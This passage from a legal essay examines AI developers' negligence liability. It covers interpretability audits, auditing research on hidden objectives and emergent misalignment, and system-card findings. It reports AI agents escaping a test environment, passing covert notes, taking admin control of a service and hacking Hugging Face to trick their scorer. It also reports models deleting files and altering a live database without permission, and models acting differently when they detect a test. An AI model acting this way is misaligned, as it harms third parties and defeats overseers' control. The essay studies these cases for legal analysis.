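Courts have long accepted some form of the first premise, but with limits that matter here. The second and third depend on what an inspection costs and how often it works.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, had pleaded that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health. The dispute is then about how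 thoroughly a developer has to look for faults.

### What a developer ought to know

The first premise states the rule of constructive knowledge, which prevents a defendant from benefiting from not knowing something it could easily have found out. American courts have applied the rule strictly to manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit held a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert. The manufacturer had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test its own product, with effort in proportion to the danger.

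The Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) shows the limit of constructive knowledge. In October 1947, two men were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. Their spinal anaesthetic came in glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep germs off the needle. Phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had inspected each ampoule by eye before using it.

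Some other hospitals dyed the disinfectant a deep colour so that a leak would show, and the defence conceded that this would probably have exposed the contamination. Lord Justice Somervell pointed out that Graham would only have had to ask a nurse to do it. The two men still lost. Lord Justice Denning said that the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and a competent anaesthetist would not have known of the danger in 1947, because British anaesthetists first learned of it from a book published in 1951.

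The dye made a hidden fault in the ampoules visible, roughly as interpretability might do for a fault in a model. *Roe* therefore weakens the family's case, because showing that a cheap method would have worked is not enough if the defendant had no reason to use it.

AI developers do have a reason, since they know that models learn stray correlations. The developer might reply that Graham also knew that glass can crack, which is why he looked. But he didn't know that a crack could escape a careful examination. A developer that tested its agent's outputs carefully could therefore rely on *Roe* only while competent developers still believed that such tests would catch any serious fault. Researchers have since published examples of faults that standard tests missed, so the comparison now favours the family more than it would have a few years ago.

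Somervell also considered motive. A driver who is late for an appointment has a reason to take a risk, but Graham had nothing to gain by leaving out the dye. A developer that skips an inspection saves money and reaches the market sooner, so a court may be less ready to accept that the developer never thought of the precaution.

### What other developers do

The injured men in *Roe* pointed out that some hospitals used dye, but Somervell thought it would be wrong to infer negligence from that alone. By the same reasoning, the family could not win just by proving that a few leading laboratories inspect their models' internals, and the developer could not win just by proving that most of its competitors do not.

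Learned Hand gave the classic explanation in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Their crews had no working radio receivers on which to hear storm warnings. Tug owners generally left crews to bring their own radios. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He found the tugs unseaworthy without radios, which by then were cheap and fairly reliable.

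In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington went further. Barbara Helling had visited the same eye doctors for years about her contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes when she was 32, and found that glaucoma had already destroyed most of her sight. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent anyway, without leaving the question to a jury. It stressed that the test was simple, harmless, relatively inexpensive and conclusive.

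*Helling* is unusual because American courts normally let medical custom set the standard for doctors. The court considered the cost of testing one patient, not the cost of finding one case. If each test cost $10, doctors would spend $250,000 for each case they found among young patients. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, admitted that it came close to strict liability, since the doctors had met all of their profession's standards.

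Courts defer less to an ordinary business than to a doctor, so the developer would probably face the rule in *The T.J. Hooper*. But interpretability may not resemble a radio, because someone who inspects a neural network has to choose a method, interpret ambiguous results and decide when to stop. A radio either receives the forecast or does not, and the pressure test gave a number that any eye doctor could read. Editing a patient's file and rerunning the agent is much closer to the pressure test, and custom would be a weak defense for a developer that omitted it.

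Industry standards may eventually settle some of this. Htin proposes that courts treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already has a safe harbour for developers that follow a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Elsewhere, a court could use Hand's reasoning to find that the standard itself had fallen behind.

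### The price of an audit

The Hand formula is one way to decide whether reasonable care included inspecting an AI system's internals. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a hidden fault in the scheduling agent will cause a $10 million loss at one hospital. The expected loss is $200,000. An audit can prevent only the part of that loss caused by faults it finds.

| Cost of audit | Share of faults found | Expected loss avoided | Required by the formula? |
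|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% | $100,000 | No |
| $60,000 | 80% | $160,000 | Yes |

A developer that refused the first audit would have acted reasonably, even if the audit would have found the missed appointments, but refusing the second would have been careless. Progress in interpretability can therefore turn an optional precaution into a required one without any change in the law.

Both results assume that the developer fixes every fault it finds. If it can repair only a share r of them, and if C is the cost of the audit, F the cost of dealing with false alarms and d the share of faults found, then the formula requires the audit when

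C + F < d × r × P × L.

The $60,000 audit is worth buying if it raises no false alarms and the developer can repair more than 37.5% of the faults it finds. Some repairs take little training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had begun to give malicious answers after training on insecure code, and almost eliminated those answers by training it on 120 examples of secure code. They warn that other kinds of bad behaviour may be harder to fix.

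False alarms can make an audit too expensive to be worthwhile. Without them, the $60,000 audit saves $100,000 more than it costs. Suppose it also flags 99 harmless influences, as in the earlier example of a developer searching through a thousand. If ruling out each one costs more than about $1,010, the audit costs more than it saves.

Wider sales, by contrast, make an audit easier to justify. A developer pays for an audit once, but a fault in its agent endangers patients at every hospital that uses it. With three hospitals facing the same risk, even the first audit would cost $200,000 and save $300,000. A company with a large market will therefore find it hard to argue that inspection was too expensive, while a small company with a single customer may succeed.

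The developer can also point out that it had a cheaper way to find many of the same faults. Suppose $20,000 of behavioural testing would catch 60% of them at one hospital, leaving an expected loss of $80,000. A $60,000 audit of the model's internals would then be worthwhile only if it caught more than three quarters of the remaining faults. In a negligence case, the audit should be judged by how much it adds to the tests that a careful developer would already have run.

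### Warning signs inside the model

Wang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can add something. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, after they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

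The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. Out of 2.1 million latents, they identified ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most important, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from the well-behaved ones.

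They then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. The toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. At that point the models still showed 0% bad behaviour on a test of 44 prompts. It appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for computer code.

A developer monitoring the latent would have had a warning that its ordinary test did not give. But the warning was about the training data, and the models trained with 5% bad examples may have had no fault. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks is a better example of a missed fault. It also scored 0% on the main test, but the latent was more active in it, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

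Later work suggests that the finding extends beyond OpenAI's model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four models whose parameters anyone can download. Strengthening one feature made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, had already reported that directions of this kind can also flag troublesome training data before a model is trained on it.

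Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for, could provoke it reliably and had a copy of the model from before a short period of extra training. When they ranked the latents without using the test prompts, the toxic persona latent was still among the top hundred, but they did not test whether someone who didn't already know the answer could identify which of those hundred caused harm. The hospital's developer would have had to notice a much narrower fault. If it had adapted a supplier's model, it could at least have compared its version with the original and asked why a latent for unreliable people had become more active.

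### Searching for a fault nobody has described

Other researchers have tested whether an investigator can find a fault without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams the model that secretly exploited its graders' biases, without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the fault using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

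One model and four teams are too few to show how often inspection works. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One model flattered users, another secretly favoured Russia's interests, and a third gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

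The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tools were behavioural ones that used another AI model to generate many varied prompts, and the most successful of them raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

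One reason is that an investigator can't use evidence it doesn't understand. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A developer in the same position would have had the relevant feature somewhere in its records, but a court could fairly charge it with knowledge of the fault only if a competent engineer would have seen what the feature meant.

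Another tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, often produced admissions of faults the model did not have, and the success rate dropped to 22.3%. Allowing ten guesses also makes the results look better than they would to a developer, which would have to investigate all ten.

Average detection rates hide large differences between faults. The agent, using conversation alone, noticed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It noticed a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts on the models that were easiest to audit. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, while two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. Repeating an audit is a sensible precaution against bad luck, but it helps little if the method can hardly detect the fault.

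These results come from a small investigator model released in 2025, and stronger ones may make better use of internal evidence. Behavioural tests also have a weakness that cheaper prompts will not fix. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the difference may be detectable only in its activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another contest in which investigators without access to the internals could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

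### Natural faults may be harder to find

Researchers planted all these faults, and may have done so in ways that made them easy to see. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as steering conversations about food towards Italian dishes or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easily a tool found the same quirk in different models should then have come mainly from the training method.

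The differences were large. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led an investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models. The rate was 16.3% in new models that learned the same quirks only by imitating the first ones, and 10.8% when the researchers had worked the quirk into a model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards.

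The scheduling agent probably acquired its habit in much like that last way, from thousands of ordinary records that nobody intended to teach it about missed appointments. The models in the study were tiny and their quirks trivial, so the percentages will not carry over to a commercial agent. They are still a good reason to distrust an expert who says an inspection would have found the agent's fault because the method works well on planted faults.

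On this evidence, the family would struggle to prove that looking inside the agent would, by itself, probably have revealed its reliance on missed appointments. The family may not need to prove this, because editing patient files and comparing the scores would have exposed the 30-point drop. It can argue that proper testing would have revealed the fault, and keep the rest of its argument. That will not work for a fault that no sensible list of tests would have included, but current interpretability methods also have their least convincing record on such faults.

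### Judging the search without hindsight

Jurors learn about the missed appointments before they decide whether the developer should have found them. Psychologists call the resulting error hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski measured it in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) by giving people evidence about whether a city should guard against a flood. Three quarters of those who considered the question in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who knew a flood had happened thought the city negligent for reaching the same conclusion.

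A small error of this kind can decide a case. The $200,000 audit in the example was not required at a 2% chance of the loss, but it would be if jurors put the chance above 4%. A juror who has just heard how the patient died could easily overestimate the chance by that much.

Htin argues that hindsight bias is especially harmful in AI cases. When nobody can explain how a system failed, a court has little evidence beyond the failure itself. Interpretability could help by showing that the fault arose from an obscure combination of facts that few people would have thought to examine. But it could also make the bias worse. An attribution graph with a clear path from "missed appointments" to "low priority" makes the fault look obvious, even though an analyst may have discarded thousands of other connections to draw it.

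The auditing experiments suggest a fairer way to answer the question. An expert could give the agent, as it was before the death, to several investigators who know nothing about the case, and count how many find the fault. The investigators should have a realistic budget and only the tools that existed at the time. If nine out of ten found the fault, the developer would have little excuse for missing it. If only one did, and listed it among several wrong guesses, the family's expert would have to explain why a reasonable developer would have identified the fault.

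The restriction to older tools is important because the methods change so quickly. If an expert uses a neuron-based technique from October 2026 to find a fault in an agent that killed someone in 2025, that shows the fault existed, but not that anyone could have found it in time. Denning warned in *Roe* against judging an accident by knowledge gained later, and here even a year's difference in tools may matter.

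Publishing a method changes what is reasonable only over time. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), an English judge said that an employer must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge and not be too slow to apply it. A software company might fairly need some time to find, adapt and trust a method that a paper tested on a one-billion-parameter model. A large laboratory with its own interpretability team would have less time, because it is likely to understand the result at once.

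The relevant date also moves if the developer keeps control of the product. Ampoules are used once, but a software company can correct an agent in every hospital with an update. Htin therefore argues for a continuing duty to repair known faults, supported by a central database of AI failures. Once a type of failure had appeared there often enough, a developer could no longer call it unforeseeable. Under such a duty, the family could accept that the agent was reasonably safe at release and still blame the developer for failing to inspect it again a year later.

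### When no inspection would have found it

The family might still have a claim if the third premise fails. Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law does not cover behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court can't name a reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a developer that knows it cannot rule out serious harm can decide not to release the model, and a jury can find the decision to release it careless. This argument has support in cases about drugs too dangerous for anyone to sell.

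The argument is strongest when the remaining danger is large compared with the product's benefits. A scheduling agent that makes fewer fatal mistakes than the clerks it replaces would be reasonable to release even if it had some faults that nobody could find. A broader version of the argument failed in *Walters*.

Ramakrishnan also proposes treating a malfunction itself as evidence of negligence if the model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, or plainly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The claimant could then reach the jury without identifying the precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan reasons that the developer either failed to use a test that would have revealed a significant danger or knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

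That inference is persuasive when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, since any developer would test for it. It is weaker for a fault that careful investigators usually miss. A developer could reasonably cite the *AuditBench* results, in which an agent that was looking for faults, with good tools, still failed in more than 40% of its attempts. A judge who adopted the proposal would have to decide whether giving a cardiac patient a low priority is a fault any developer would test for or one that careful investigators usually miss.

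### The European development-risk defence

European product liability law also considers whether a defect could have been discovered, but not how much effort that would have taken. Under the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the producer put the product into circulation. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Britain's version applied if a producer of similar products might not be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission objected that this turned the defence into a negligence test.

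The European Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) because it was not convinced that British courts would misapply the directive. But it interpreted the defence strictly. The standard is the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of industry practice or what the particular producer knew, as long as that knowledge was accessible. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could not reasonably be expected to find.

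Unlike the research in that example, most interpretability research is published in English, free of charge and often with code, so a developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never read it. A technique that a rival laboratory kept to itself would probably not count. The judgment does not specify how reliable a method must be before it makes a defect discoverable, so either side could cite a tool that finds one natural fault in ten.

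An English decision suggests that the defence may be even narrower. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify infected blood. The High Court refused the defence because the medical profession already knew that some blood carried the infection. By analogy, a developer that knew its models sometimes rely on irrelevant facts could lose the defence even if no existing method would have found the particular reliance at issue. Dr Graham escaped liability because he did not know that invisible cracks were possible, but few AI developers could claim not to know that models can rely on stray correlations.

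A new directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the defence, although member states may restrict it. The defence now depends on what was discoverable at any time while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating its scheduling agent could therefore be liable for a fault that only became discoverable years after the first hospital installed the agent.

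## What developers actually know, and the incentive not to look

A developer that inspects its model may learn of a fault before it hurts anyone. The developer then has actual knowledge, not just the constructive knowledge that the law attributes to someone who failed to make a reasonable inquiry. Suppose an engineer noticed the penalty for missed appointments six weeks before the cardiac patient died and messaged a manager, who postponed the repair. The family would no longer need to prove what an audit cost or how often audits work, because it could show the jury the engineer's message and ask why nobody acted.

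### What actual knowledge adds

A developer that has already seen a fault cannot use the model's opacity as a defence for it, so the only dispute left about breach is whether the developer responded sensibly. Knowing about a danger is not in itself negligent, and a developer may reasonably leave a trivial fault alone.

Actual knowledge can also create a duty to warn. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability, a seller may have to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale. The duty depends on whether the seller can identify the customers, whether they are likely to be unaware of the danger and able to act on a warning, and whether the risk justifies the effort. A company that sells scheduling agents to hospitals, for example, knows which hospitals use the agents and can quickly write to all of those hospitals.

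The largest financial difference may be punitive damages, which American juries can add to compensation to punish the defendant. In California the claimant must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Carelessly failing to discover a danger does not meet that standard. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions. After one such collision killed the driver and severely burned a 13-year-old passenger, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which the appeal court upheld.

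### Findings in system cards

AI developers publish some of what they know in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. In April 2026 Anthropic released a card for Claude Mythos Preview that included findings about the model's internal activity. Researchers chose sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, then searched samples of the model's training episodes for moments when those features were unusually active. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model was looking through a computer's files for the criteria it would be scored on.

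That finding would be weak evidence of notice in most injury cases. It concerns one episode in training, and an engineer who read about it would not know which customers were at risk or what to change for them.

Another investigation in the card examined drastic steps that the model had sometimes taken without proper permission while Anthropic's staff were using it for programming. The card's examples include deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete and altering a live database in response to a diagnostic question. The researchers cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step, changed the model's activations and let it continue. Strengthening patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had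 the opposite effect.

Anthropic ran these experiments on earlier versions and believes that the final version takes such actions much less often and less severely. If the final version nevertheless wiped a customer's database, the customer could use the card to show that Anthropic had known about this kind of harm, although the transcripts alone would have been enough to show that. The internal work also partly explained the behavior and suggested a possible precaution, making the model deliberate before it ran any command it could not undo. But publishing the card also helps Anthropic, because customers who have read it have been warned.

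The card reports that features related to danger or rule-breaking were often active during these actions. In a negligence case, that activity matters only once someone at the company has seen it or should have, because negligence law is concerned with what people knew. A lawyer might still tell a jury that the model "knew" it was doing wrong.

Some internal findings give a developer notice that a safeguard is weak without pointing to any particular harm. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses such a finding from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to an automated review of the model's internals, in 43% of audit transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. A patient could not use that figure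 to prove that Anthropic had foreseen an injury, but a developer that had seen it would have less excuse for relying on good test results alone.

In the hospital case, knowing that language models sometimes rely on irrelevant details would put the developer on notice only that it should test for them. Knowing that this agent ranked some urgent patients too low for non-medical reasons would make the kind of harm that occurred foreseeable, even if nobody had identified the reasons. If the developer had a report showing that the agent lowered patients' scores by 30 points for missed appointments, it would also know what to fix. The family needs to show the second level of knowledge to prove foreseeability, and the third would make it very hard for the developer to argue that it did not know what to do.

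### Flags on users' conversations

A company that monitors conversations can learn that a particular person is in danger. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son's suicide. They allege in their complaint that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

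Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation organisation, describes a different kind of knowledge in announcing three suits filed in San Francisco in October. One suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's safeguards were insufficient and that young people are not equipped for a product designed to maximise engagement. The claimants in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The organisation accuses OpenAI of knowingly exposing the public to these risks, but its announcement mentions no internal flag on any of the three users. The suits are expected to join a coordinated group of cases about the design and release of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

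To prove that OpenAI knew its design was dangerous, the claimants might rely on internal research into how GPT-4o affected users in general. The Raine family can point to records about their son, which bear directly on whether the company could have foreseen harm to him. Neither allegation requires anyone to explain how the model works internally, although interpretability might show why its safeguards failed.

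It is less clear that an automatic flag amounts to actual knowledge. Courts normally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, and perhaps no employee ever read the scores. OpenAI could also point to the number of conversations involved. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But software can respond to a flag without an employee, for example by ending the conversation. A company that builds a detection system but sets up no response to its flags would probably have constructive knowledge of what the system detects.

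### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI described the earlier warnings in a technical report published that August. In May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages. Late that month, some used a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the test did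 not need to stop. On July 5, after the service crashed, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents found another flaw and reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. This may be a weak defence. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a criminal case about unreported cash transactions, a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that a bank's knowledge is the sum of what all its employees know. Other courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge in this way, particularly to prove intent. Hugging Face might not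 need the doctrine in a negligence claim, because it could argue that a reasonable company would have passed the warnings on.

By July 7, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in these tests could get past network controls and take over a service. An intrusion by agents with hacking skills and a way onto the internet was by then a foreseeable kind of harm, even though nobody knew about the specific flaw the agents would use to carry it out. Keeping the tests offline until someone had explained the May and June episodes was an obvious precaution.

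Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had no actual knowledge of the intrusion until about a week after its agents breached Hugging Face. Yet much of the evidence was in plain English. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting improperly obtained answers.

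The incident also put other developers on notice. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Partly because of these disclosures, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. A company that has revised its risk rating cannot easily argue in court that it had never considered the danger.

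How far this notice extends depends on how closely the next accident resembles the July incident. American courts generally admit earlier accidents as evidence of notice only if they resemble the one in dispute, though they may require less similarity for notice than for proving a defect. The agents in July had a nearly impossible task, a very large computing budget and none of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. A hospital scheduling agent that misreads a patient's file has little in common with them. One that copies patient records to a public website because its storage is full is more similar, because it has worked around an obstacle in a way its developer never intended. After July 2026, a developer would find it harder to call that behaviour unimaginable.

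### Rane's paradox

OpenAI had several warnings because it ran demanding tests and monitored them, and a company that did less would have had fewer. Sunayana Rane describes the resulting problem in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026). Ordinary people cannot foresee what an AI system will do, because its mistakes differ from human ones and its fluent language suggests a human understanding that it lacks. Developers could foresee much more if they spent the time and money, but they have the least incentive to try.

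One of Rane's examples is a hiring tool that has learned to reject student athletes, people with red hair and applicants from a certain postcode. None of these groups has special protection under American discrimination law, so the developer is not obliged to test for such biases. The applicants are unlikely to find out why they were rejected. Testing would cost money and create a record that somebody could use against the company.

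The earlier example of the hospital's scheduling agent shows when a developer can save money by not looking. There was a 2% chance of a $10 million loss, and a $60,000 audit found 80% of faults. Suppose the developer can repair 90% of the faults it finds but releases the agent whatever happens. If the developer never audited the agent, the family has a 30% chance of winning. If it did, the family is certain to win over a fault the developer found and left in place, but has only a 10% chance if a careful audit missed the fault.

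| Expected cost to the developer | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | $0 | $60,000 |
| Damages where nobody looked | $60,000 | $0 |
| Damages for faults found but not repaired | $0 | $16,000 |
| Damages for faults the audit missed | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $80,000 |

The audit would spare patients $144,000 of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it, but the developer saves $20,000 by skipping it. Skipping it would no longer save money if families who can show that the developer never looked won more than 40% of the time. Rane's paradox is therefore strongest where injured people rarely sue or rarely win, as with the rejected job applicants, and weaker where a death leads to an investigation and a well-funded claim.

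### Whether ignorance protects

Ignorance is a poor defence to ordinary negligence because the rule of constructive knowledge treats people as knowing what they should have known. It offers more protection against punitive damages and other claims that require actual knowledge. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits that protection by treating some people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it.

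The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents but did not tell him it was a copy. The court required proof that a defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, a stricter standard than recklessness.

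A developer that never buys an audit would probably not meet that test, because it may have no belief about missed appointments. The case would be different if an engineer reported that a latent for unreliable people was active when the agent ranked patients, and a manager cancelled the follow-up study to keep the result out of the company's files. The manager would have suspected a particular fault and acted to avoid confirming it. The cancellation would probably also leave a trail of messages, which could look worse to a jury than the study would have.

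Wilful blindness therefore applies to companies that stop looking after a warning, but not to those that arrange never to receive one. Rane's concern is the second group.

### Presumptions and mandatory disclosure

Rane proposes that courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where its decisions could seriously harm people. Developers could rebut these presumptions by publishing detailed studies of how their systems behave, letting independent testers try a representative range of real uses, and making the data and code behind the results available for checking. They would also need a fresh review before anyone used a system for a new purpose.

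Such a presumption would address the incentive directly. If the family's chance of winning against a developer that never looked rose from 30% to 70%, skipping the audit in the example would cost $140,000, while buying it would still cost $80,000. The presumption would also fill a gap in evidence law, which lets courts penalise a party for destroying records but usually not for failing to create them.

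The presumption against using AI in dangerous settings is too broad. It would apply to the scheduling agent even if the agent made fewer fatal mistakes than the clerks it replaced. A narrower version would apply only to a developer that had not run a test its competitors could reasonably have run, and only to a fault that the test might have revealed. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the test would probably have missed the fault. Even this version might encourage companies to run long lists of easy tests, so a court would have to consider the quality of the tests.

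Rane also supports mandatory disclosure, citing the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models. Rane's claim that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong is out of date, because system cards contain many. The better criticism is that developers largely choose what to put in them. If a law only requires a company to publish the results it has, the company gains another reason not to produce any, so disclosure rules also need to specify some of the tests.

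European politicians disagree about whether to add liability to such rules. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. The Hugging Face intrusion is a reason to cover both, because it happened before OpenAI had released either model involved, and product liability law mainly concerns products already on the market. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

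### Repairs after the harm

American law already bars claimants from using one kind of safety work as proof of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If the developer removed missed appointments from the agent's input a week after the patient died, the family could not present the change as an admission. The family could still use it for other purposes, such as proving that the change was feasible if the developer disputed that.

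The rule gives AI companies limited protection. Federal courts have generally applied it to repairs but not to the investigations that led to them, so the analysis that identified the missed appointments could still be admitted as evidence. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in dispute, so an update in March is protected in a lawsuit over a death in February, but not in one over a death in April at a hospital that never installed it. State rules vary. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's equivalent does not apply to strict product liability, which could matter in the coordinated cases against OpenAI.

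### Shielding research from the courts

Developers could ask for broader protection that covers their interpretability teams' findings as well as later repairs. Congress gave hospitals similar protection in a 2005 law. Claimants generally cannot obtain the analyses that hospitals prepare for specialist patient-safety organisations, although ordinary medical records remain available. This is meant to help staff discuss mistakes more honestly, without worrying that what they say will be used in a lawsuit. Rane would allow safe harbours for developers that volunteer information about dangers, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

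American courts have been sceptical when companies ask for this kind of protection and no statute grants it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted a cruise line's records of safety reviews from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit refused to recognise a privilege for routine safety reviews. It said companies have plenty of other reasons to conduct them, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

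AI developers have similar reasons. They use interpretability to fix their products as well as to study risks, and much of that work would continue without legal protection. The figures for the scheduling agent also suggest that a legal shield would do little to persuade a reluctant company to look. If the family could never use the audit's findings, the family's chance of winning over an unrepaired fault might fall from certainty to the original 30%. Auditing would then cost the developer $68,800 in total, still more than the $60,000 cost of doing nothing. In this example, the price of the audit and the weakness of claims against companies that never looked discourage inspection more than the fear of creating evidence does.

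A shield would also remove some of the best evidence from the cases where the developer behaved worst. Without Ford's crash tests, Grimshaw's lawyers would have found it much harder to prove that the company knew about the fuel tank's defect. A developer could send every troubling result through a protected research team and publish the reassuring results in a system card. The family has no model of its own to study, so it could not easily replace the missing evidence.

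A narrower rule would encourage research with less harm to claimants. The law could bar punitive damages against a developer that promptly investigated a fault and either repaired it or warned its customers, but still let claimants use the findings to prove what the developer knew and when. Similarly, American air-accident law bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official report on a crash but lets them use its investigators' factual findings. In the hospital case, a court might exclude the engineer's speculation about who was to blame but would still admit the 30-point penalty and the date on which the engineer found it.

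## Proving what caused the harm

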